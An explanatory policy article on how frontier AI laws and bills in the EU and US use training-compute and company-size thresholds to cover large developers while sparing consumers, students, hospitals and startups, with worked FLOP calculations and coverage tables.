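# How AI rules can target frontier development and spare consumers and ordinary machine learning

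## What would it mean for an AI rule to spare consumers and ordinary machine learning?

Several enacted and proposed rules for advanced artificial intelligence target a small number of companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These companies, called frontier developers, train frontier models, which are foundation models (models that learn from broad data and can serve many tasks) that a given law covers because of their scale or capability. Such rules include the European Union's AI Act of 2024, several California bills, and an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. They leave out nearly everybody else, including people who chat with an AI system or play games on a graphics card, and the students, hospitals and small firms that do ordinary machine-learning work, meaning training and experiments far below frontier scale.

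Supporters of such rules usually promise, in different words, that the rules won't affect anyone outside their scope. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented a California bill, SB 53, as a transparency requirement for "the largest AI companies". The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* state that developers who adapt someone else's model take on a provider's duties only if they modify it significantly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that a threshold based on computing power can single out potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities or individual researchers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to monitor the chips used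 in large training runs that is meant to leave consumer devices alone and keep developers' models and data confidential.

These assurances go to different people and concern different things. A rule can honour one of them and break another.

### Four promises

The device promise means that nobody restricts or inspects the phone, laptop or gaming computer that a person owns. Shavit confines the monitoring scheme to specialised data-centre chips for this reason, and writes that enforcing AI rules on everybody's hardware would mean policing personal computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit concedes that the scheme therefore misses small models trained on consumer graphics processors (GPUs), as well as large models that somebody copies and then runs or fine-tunes at home. Some of these models could do serious harm.

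The product promise is that the AI services people use stay available at a similar price and quality. Leaving devices alone does little to secure this, because a chatbot normally runs in its developer's data centre, where the rule does apply. SB 27, a bill introduced in the California legislature on December 8, 2026, shows how a drafter might try to protect the product. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that a very large developer may use for frontier research and development. It would also impose a deployment lag, a set period in which the company could serve a new model to customers but could not use it to automate its own frontier research. Customers would therefore get the new model at once, but the one after it might arrive later than it otherwise would. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill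 and advised one of its co-sponsors, hope it will slow AI development. If it does, this intended slowdown would delay future improvements that some consumers count as part of the product.

A rule that spares consumers might also promise not to monitor their private use of AI. If a law required every provider to store users' conversations and hand them to an inspector, few people would call themselves unaffected, even if their phones worked as before and their subscriptions cost the same. Shavit's confidentiality guarantee concerns developers' trade secrets and training data, so it doesn't cover users' conversations.

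The developer promise, which is separate from all of these, is that everyday training needs no permission or paperwork. A permit requirement stops work until the permit comes, whereas a reporting duty takes time but lets the work continue. Even exempt developers face a smaller burden, since they have to find out that they are exempt. Shavit's scheme keeps the device promise but fits the developer promise less well, because owners of monitored data-centre chips would have to keep records even of small runs.

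### How to measure a training run

The promise to developers is easier to keep if everyday work is far from frontier work, and there is a standard way to measure that distance.

A model consists of a large set of numbers called parameters. Training means feeding the model data and adjusting the parameters so that its predictions improve. For a language model, the data is text cut into word fragments called tokens. Developers begin with pre-training, one long run over broad data, and may follow it with fine-tuning, further training for a particular use. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at usually around 1 per cent of the computing used in pre-training. The largest share they knew of was about 14 per cent, leaving aside one small robotics model. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. One answer takes very little computing, but a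 popular model produces so many that inference can eventually use more computing than training, by several orders of magnitude according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

Training compute is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. The difference is like that between the distance a car has covered and its speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 processor has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

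A developer can estimate the total before training starts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, set out the reasoning. For each token the model first makes a prediction, the forward pass, in which every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. With N parameters that makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much, or 4N. Training on one token therefore takes about 6N operations, and training on D tokens takes

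C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute. N covers only the parameters that are active for a given token, which matters because many current models send each token through just a part of the network. The formula also ignores some work that grows with the length of the text. The error from this is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 per cent. Inference needs only the forward pass, so an answer of 1,000 tokens from a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than a second of a data-centre chip's time.

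A second method is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run, and the fraction of top speed they achieve in practice. This requires no details of the model. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when an outsider has to guess some inputs. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines under the AI Act and asks for an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent.

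Which computing counts toward the total is partly a matter of convention. The Commission includes the computing a developer uses to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes evaluations and exploratory experiments that contribute only through what people learned from them. A firm can therefore use considerably more FLOP than its official total.

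### Four jobs, from a gaming card to a frontier run

A student who trains a small model for a week on one gaming card would use about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming the card delivers 5 × 10¹³ useful FLOP per second. That would be enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on 50 billion tokens.

A hospital fine-tunes an existing 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of its own clinical notes. By the formula, this takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, not much more than the student used. If the original developer had pre-trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, that would have taken 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 150,000 times as much as the hospital's fine-tuning. The student's job runs on equipment in a bedroom, but the hospital will probably rent several H100s, Nvidia's widely used data-centre chips, because the model's parameters alone fill 140 gigabytes in the common 16-bit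 format and a standard H100 holds 80.

A regulator can infer little about the compute used in a training run from the size of the model alone. A startup that trains a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens uses 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a similar run among the Commission's worked examples, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another of the examples has only 1 billion parameters but ran for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s and used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly nine times as much as the 3.8-billion-parameter model.

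The last job is a frontier training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer would reach that figure by, for example, training a model with one trillion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens.

These numbers can be converted into hardware requirements using the H100 chip, whose top speed is close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit format. Erben and colleagues report that language-model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 per cent of that speed. At 40 per cent, one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day. Reaching a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore take about 290,000 chip-days, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days.

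| Job | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on data-centre chips | How many such jobs make 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, one gaming card for a week | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 21 hours on one chip | about 330,000 |
| Hospital, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 29 chip-hours | about 240,000 |
| Startup, training a 7-billion-parameter model | 8.4 × 10²² | 2,400 chip-days | about 120 |
| Frontier run | 10²⁶ | 2.9 million chip-days | one-tenth of one |

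Shavit's conversion gives smaller numbers, about 115,000 H100-days for a run just under 10²⁵ FLOP, because it assumes that chips run at top speed throughout. The 40 per cent figure fits a real case reasonably well. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, and at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each they would have needed about 67 days, within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as typical for leading models. Newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic are faster, so the number of chips needed to reach a given threshold falls over time.

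### Why the boundary looks easy

One chip-day is about the size of the student's project, or the hospital's. A rule that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP applies only to projects at least 290,000 times larger, roughly. The student would have to run the gaming card for some 6,300 years to reach that threshold. Even if their estimates were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the student and the hospital would both still be below it, and they can confirm this with a rough calculation before they begin. For them, the developer promise looks very easy to keep.

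Cost and hardware also separate frontier development from consumer use and ordinary machine learning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, a sum developers are unlikely to spend unintentionally. A frontier run also needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Shavit compares the chips' connection speeds, which are 900 gigabytes per second for an H100 and 64 for the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Training a large model on gaming cards is possible in principle, but much slower.

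The startup is in a less comfortable position. Its training compute is a factor of 120 below 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a wide margin today, but legislators also use lower thresholds. The Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a text-generating model is general-purpose, which brings some basic duties. The startup's figure of 8.4 × 10²² is 16 per cent below that. With the permitted error of 30 per cent, the true figure could be as high as 1.09 × 10²³, so the startup cannot be sure which side of the threshold it is on. How easily a compute threshold separates the frontier from everyone else therefore depends heavily on where legislators set it.

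A rule that cleanly separated large training runs from small ones would spare students and hospitals, but it would leave open whether the large runs are the ones that deserve attention. Such a rule sorts runs only by size, and Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime and differs at most in code and data.

### Where a rule can attach

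Compute is only one possible basis for an AI rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote at the governor's request, sorts possible thresholds by whether they measure the developer, the cost of development, the model or its impact on society. With rules on hardware and individual computing jobs included, a rule can apply to five things: the model, the company, the chip or cluster, the computing job, and the use. Any of these rules can be over-inclusive, covering harmless work, or under-inclusive, missing dangerous work.

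A rule on models applies to any model that exceeds a compute threshold or meets a capability test, but a compute threshold can miss a small, specialized model that is dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours, it generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents.

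A rule that applies to companies based on criteria such as headcount or revenue can miss a small laboratory with an influential model and cover a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. The California report cites DeepSeek as such a small developer and says that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures.

Inspectors can count chips, but the same chip can serve a frontier training run, a climate model or the hospital's fine-tuning. A rule that ignored what the chips were used for would treat the hospital and the student quite differently, even though their projects use almost the same number of FLOP.

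SB 27 applies to individual computing jobs, limiting those used for research but not those that serve customers. Someone therefore has to classify jobs by purpose, and a company under a cap has an incentive to describe its research as something else.

Rules on use, such as rules for AI in hiring or medicine, address harm most directly, but they fall more on the employer or hospital than on the company that trained the model. They also come late. The California report notes that a model's impact can be measured only after release, when it is too late to ask for different training practices.

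Drafters can combine these tests, and how they join them matters as much as which ones they pick. As Lifland and colleagues describe it, SB 27 applies to a developer only if it has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development over the past twelve months and has also trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The startup meets neither condition, so it is exempt. But a laboratory that spends $900 million on frontier research and development and trains a model above the compute threshold is also exempt. Joining tests with "or" covers more developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and also lets the Commission designate models below that threshold on other grounds, such as their capabilities or their number of users. This catches more of the dangerous cases, but developers below the threshold are less certain to remain exempt.

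## Whom do current laws and bills cover, and whom do they leave out?

By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier models. Two bills could change who is covered. The FRONTIER Act, in the US House of Representatives, would displace much of the state legislation, and California's AB 1 would make that state's law stricter and broader.

Most of the American laws and bills first use a compute threshold to determine which models, and therefore which developers, they cover. They then use company size to determine which of those developers have the heavier duties. The main one is usually to publish a safety framework explaining how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Developers that meet only the compute test have lighter duties, typically to publish a short report on each new model and to report serious incidents. A company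 that meets only the size test, such as a supermarket chain with high revenue, has no duties.

| Law or bill | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Size test | Main duties | What falls outside | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ as a sign of a general-purpose model; 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk | None | Above 10²³: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data. Above 10²⁵: also risk assessment, incident reports, security | Models solely for scientific research; open-source models, from some basic duties | Duties apply since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
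| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | All: model report, incident reports. Large: framework, risk summaries | Models at or below 10²⁶. No exemption for research, universities or open-source models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | As in California | Close to California's, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | Models at or below 10²⁶; universities doing academic research; Empire AI | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
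| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | As in California | Close to California's, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers | Models at or below 10²⁶ | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; a higher tier at $5 billion and $10 billion | All: model report, incident reports. Large: framework, audit, registration. Very large: continuing outside assessment | Models at or below 10²⁶. No research or open-source exemption in its definitions | Introduced July 2026, referred to committee |
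| California AB 1 (bill) | 10²⁵ | More than $100 million a year on frontier research and development | SB 53's duties, strengthened; evaluators inside large developers | Models at or below 10²⁵ | Introduced December 7, 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶; 10²³ for mainly biological data | None | Reports to the federal government | Models below the thresholds | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (bill) | 10²⁶, plus training cost above $100 million | None beyond the cost | Safety protocol before training, means of shutdown, audits | Smaller or cheaper models | Vetoed September 2024 |

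### From compute alone to compute and money

President Biden's October 2023 order relied on compute alone. It required developers to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, such as protein sequences. The lower threshold could cover quite small firms. ESM3, a protein model that the startup EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, which is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

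SB 1047, Senator Wiener's California bill of 2024, kept the 10²⁶ threshold and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The two thresholds are close together. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million hours on H100 chips at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, which would cost about $139 million at $2 an hour. At any price below about $1.44 an hour, the bill would not have covered the same run.

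SB 1047 would have required the developers it covered to have a safety protocol before training started, be able to shut a model down, and undergo third-party audits, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that July. It would also have banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected in part that it looked only at the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, more specialized ones might prove as dangerous. The working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* was convened after the veto, and SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's attempt to put its recommendations into law.

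### How legislators narrowed SB 53

In early July 2025, SB 53 applied to anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The committee then added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to its July analysis.

In September the revenue threshold went up to $500 million. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists thirteen ways the bill had become narrower since July "to address opposition concerns". Only three directly concern smaller developers or less advanced models: the higher revenue threshold, a simpler report for frontier developers below it, and the removal of foundation models under the compute threshold. Under the July text, a company that had trained a single model above 10²⁶ owed a transparency report for every new foundation model it released, including small ones. The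 final law requires reports only for models that are themselves above the compute threshold.

Most of the other changes also helped the largest companies, so protecting startups does not explain all of them. Legislators dropped the independent audits that were due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some types of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. The change to incident reporting has already drawn a complaint. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act* (2026), a page presenting AB 1, says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's threshold for a report to the government. Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee that wrote both analyses.

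Unlike the July compromise, the final law covers laboratories that train enormous models but have little revenue. The compromise excluded them by putting the $100 million test in its definition of a covered developer. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text that Newsom signed, such a laboratory is a "frontier developer". It must publish a report with each new frontier model, including details such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It also may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

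A developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates (companies under common control), exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory therefore counts as large if it belongs to a company with enough revenue. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments for each new model, and send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a small frontier developer that never published its report would violate the law but would not face a civil penalty under it.

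The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final votes, reproduces letters from both sides of the dispute over the size test. Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, supported the bill and praised its exemptions for smaller companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wanted the bill to base coverage on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and cited DeepSeek, as the California report had. Their letter slightly overstates the gap in coverage by describing the bill as covering models above 10²⁶ operations only when the developer has $500 million in revenue. That is true only of the bill's heavy duties. The law's findings also state that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

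### New York and Illinois

New York originally used a different test from California's to define frontier models, but later adopted California's. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* describes the original RAISE Act as defining a frontier model as one that required more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The original Act also counted a model as frontier if its developer had spent more than $5 million distilling it from a frontier model, that is, training it on the larger model's outputs.

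The size test kept that second clause from seriously threatening startups. The duties fell only on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million on distillation would have produced a frontier model under the law but would have had no duties. An established laboratory could not have escaped its duties by distilling its best model into a cheaper one.

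According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended law has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, but its scope still differs in two ways, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts some academic institutions.

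Illinois followed in July 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the definitions in the three state laws nearly identical. The main new requirement in Illinois is an annual audit by an independent third party, which applies only to large frontier developers. California had removed a similar requirement the year before. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the framework and audit duties start on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

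### Europe's two compute lines

The EU AI Act has no revenue test for these duties. It uses two compute thresholds, and models above the higher one carry heavier duties. The lower one, 10²³ FLOP, helps identify which models that generate text, speech, images or video are general-purpose. It is only indicative, so a model that exceeds it but can only transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

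The provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and does not pose the systemic risk that the law presumes. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's "digital omnibus" of November 2025 proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses of AI but did not change the 10²⁵ threshold.

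The EU's AI Act allows for simpler ways of complying for small and medium-sized firms, but a firm with twenty employees and a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the same core obligations as Google. In California, the same firm would have no obligations until its model passed 10²⁶ operations, and only the light duties after that. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two thresholds, so a model of its size is presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU law but is not a frontier model under California's.

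### Two bills that would redraw the scope

The *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has sponsors from both parties. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but divides developers into three tiers. Every frontier developer would have to publish model reports and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit, and they could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration with the Commerce Department. Very large developers would have to hire a government-licensed organization to assess, at least every six months, whether their precautions are adequate.

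To count as large, a developer and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the preceding 36 months. For the very large tier, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A developer must meet both thresholds, so a laboratory with investors but no product would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $20 billion. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal for a federal, state or international transparency law suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. That proposal would have covered the same laboratory because meeting either cutoff would be enough.

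The lowest tier also has less protection than in California. Small frontier developers would face penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the frontier developer's size.

Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from setting their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and would override the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate how people use AI. If Congress passed the bill as it stands, a developer that trains models with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would probably have no such duties anywhere in the United States.

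AB 1 would cover those developers. Mowshowitz (2026), who strongly endorses the bill in *RTFB*, reports that it lowers SB 53's model threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. It also replaces the revenue test. Bauer-Kahan's office says a developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so a company could no longer stay in the lighter tier just because it had few customers. Large developers would have to accept state-assigned evaluators working inside the company. The office's description does not limit some other duties to large developers, including assessing risks before using a frontier model internally or releasing it, and reporting incidents within 24 hours.

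The tenfold cut in the compute threshold also cuts the cost of becoming a frontier developer about tenfold. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million in computing, which many venture-backed startups could afford. Such a startup would have the lighter duties, and would take on the heavier ones only if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research.

The bill has only just begun its passage, and the session that will consider it starts in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The companion bill, SB 27, also has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its spending threshold is ten times higher.

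### The four jobs under each law

None of these laws or bills covers the student with the gaming card, and they almost certainly don't cover the hospital either. The computing used for the hospital's fine-tuning and the model's original training combined is below every American threshold. In Europe, the fine-tuning is almost certainly too small to count as the significant modification that would make the hospital a provider. If the hospital had started from a model already above a threshold, the answer would depend on how each law counts computing done by someone else.

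The startup's training run uses about 1/1,200 of the compute that would meet the threshold in the three state laws, and it is still far below AB 1's threshold. It comes close only to the EU's. Training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion would take 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the startup would then have the EU's basic duties if it offered the model there.

The American laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the frontier run's exact total is just over that, at 1.02 × 10²⁶. The laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer's total would normally be further above the threshold than its pre-training compute alone.

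What happens next depends on who trained the model. Suppose two laboratories train the same one. The first has annual revenue of $10 billion and spends more than that on AI. The second is new, has earned $40 million in total over three years, and spends $1.5 billion of its investors' money a year on frontier research.

| Law or bill | Student and hospital | Startup | Established laboratory | New laboratory |
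|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | None, but basic duties above 10²³ | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | None | None | Heavy duties | Light duties |
| FRONTIER Act | None | None | Heaviest tier | Lightest tier |
| AB 1 | None | None | Heavy duties | Heavy duties |
| 2023 executive order | None | None | Reports | Reports |
| SB 1047 | None | None | All duties | All duties, if the run cost over $100 million |

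The choice among these American laws makes no difference to ordinary developers. The laws differ mainly in how they treat the new laboratory. A revenue test treats it as a small business, which is reasonable if the worry is whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors, but less so if the worry is the model, which is identical to its rival's. A company that can spend $1.5 billion a year on research can presumably pay for an audit, so AB 1's spending test seems the better measure of ability to comply.

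### Research, universities and open models

The thresholds provide most of the protection for researchers, and few laws or bills explicitly exempt research. The EU AI Act has the broadest exemption. It excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, and does not regulate research and testing before a model reaches the market. A university that released a general-purpose model for anyone to use could not rely on this exemption.

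New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, as well as Empire AI, a consortium that runs shared computing for research institutions in the state. SB 53 has no equivalent exemption, even for people who might train a frontier model on CalCompute, the public computing cluster planned under the law to widen access for researchers. The definitions in the FRONTIER Act contain no academic exemption either.

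Open-source developers, who publish a model's parameters so that anyone can download and change it, are exempt from some European rules. If the licence is truly free and the parameters are public, they don't have to prepare technical documentation or information for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, models with systemic risk lose the exemption.

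SB 53 has no open-source exemption, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification, so publishing a frontier model's parameters triggers the same report as selling access to it. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of parameters as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment and report, even for a model already on sale. Under both texts, these duties fall on whoever trained the model, and someone who downloads it and only runs it has none.

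The lack of an academic exemption has almost no effect on universities when the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, because a consortium with 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach it. The same consortium could reach AB 1's threshold in nine and a half months.

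## Does training compute pick out the right models?

All of these laws and bills use a compute threshold, so they rely on the assumption that the models trained with the most compute most need attention. That assumption was reasonable in 2023. By the end of 2026 it looks weaker, at least at the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that most American legislators chose, although some of the original reasons for measuring compute have held up well.

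### Why legislators chose compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for much the same reasons as the Institute for Law and AI. Heim's earlier essay, *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), goes through those reasons one by one.

The main claim is that capability rises with training compute, and risk rises with capability. Researchers have measured scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as developers increase its size, data and compute together. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and more people come to depend on it. Heim admits that this link is perhaps the most controversial part of the case.

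The other arguments are practical. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will take, but nobody can yet test the model's abilities. A regulator can therefore use compute to decide when to ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft. Without looking at a customer's model or data, a cloud company can notice that the customer has used enough chip time to cross a threshold. A compute threshold is also hard to game. A developer might lower a model's score on one test while leaving its general abilities intact, but cutting the training compute normally produces a weaker model.

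Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold leaves out small firms and universities without needing an exemption. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after Newsom's 2024 veto, uses this to argue against critics who would measure danger directly. It argues that without some first filter, developers would have to run expensive safety evaluations on every new model. Startups could not afford that, and most of the effort would go into models that obviously lack the dangerous abilities.

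The same essay explains why regulators might set a threshold above every existing model. The concern is abilities that no model has yet, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. If such abilities appear first in the models with the most training compute, regulators can set the threshold just above the current generation, test whatever crosses it, and raise it again if they find nothing. The 10²⁶ threshold roughly fit this description when President Biden's order introduced it. Six months later, in April 2024, Heim knew of no public model that had reached it.

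### The objection that the link keeps moving

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known objection, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in July 2024. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. A Cohere policy primer makes a similar case to lawmakers. In *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments might regulate AI systems after training, Ansari (2026) summarizes Hooker as saying, more strongly, that the relationship is neither stable nor monotonic, meaning that more compute does not always bring more risk.

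Hooker and Heim disagree less about the facts than this suggests. Heim claims that compute determines performance for a given architecture and training method. That is roughly right within any one year, when the leading developers use similar methods. But a legal threshold stays in place for years, so it applies the same cutoff to models from different generations, which are built with different methods.

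Two models from 2024 show how quickly this can happen. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July, after a training run of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion active parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula from the first section gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is less than a tenth of Llama's total. Yet in DeepSeek's own comparison its model matched or beat Llama on most of the standard tests. The EU's presumption of systemic risk applies to the Llama model and not to DeepSeek's.

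### Better methods

Part of the explanation is that developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, through better data, better network designs and better training procedures. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If C₀ is the compute that some capability needs today and h is the halving time in months, then after t months it needs

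C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Biden's order was issued in October 2023, 38 months before December 2026. If the compute needed for a capability halves every eight months, one that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of that period would need only about 3.7 × 10²⁴ at the end. At the slowest rate in the range, a halving every 14 months, it would need 1.5 × 10²⁵. The exact figures aren't very reliable, because the estimate comes from models trained before 2024 and measures how well they predict text rather than how well they write malware. Still, even at the slowest rate, the compute needed falls well below the American threshold.

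The largest companies use these methods too, but the cost of serving customers gives them a reason not to keep enlarging their training runs, so their models may not stay above a fixed line. A larger model needs more computing for every answer, so a company that expects billions of queries may prefer a smaller model to a slightly better but more expensive one.

A legislature can respond by letting officials update the threshold. Heim notes that the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to amend its thresholds as algorithms improve. California, by contrast, removed the attorney general's power to adjust SB 53's definition by regulation, which the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis lists among the late changes that narrowed the bill.

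### More computing after training

Developers can also make a finished model perform better by using more computing power on each task. The model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, work for hours with software tools, or attempt the same problem many times.

Repeated attempts are the simplest example of the effect. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a chance of over 99 per cent in a hundred. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is usually smaller. The method also requires someone who can tell a success from a failure. But it suits some dangerous tasks well, such as breaking into a computer system, because the attacker needs to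 succeed only once and will know when it happens.

This takes very little compute compared with training. Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters and each attempt takes 50,000 tokens. One attempt then uses about 10¹⁶ FLOP, and a hundred use 10¹⁸, or about 40 minutes on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier. None of it counts toward the training total. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute at inference. That hundredfold saving is an illustration, not a measurement.

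Ansari compared the thresholds in the EU AI Act, Biden's order and Britain's non-statutory code of practice, and found that none attaches any duty to inference. The laws in California, New York and Illinois count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not the computing used to answer users. Ansari's explanation is that regulators built these systems around a few very long training runs because those runs used to determine what the best models could do.

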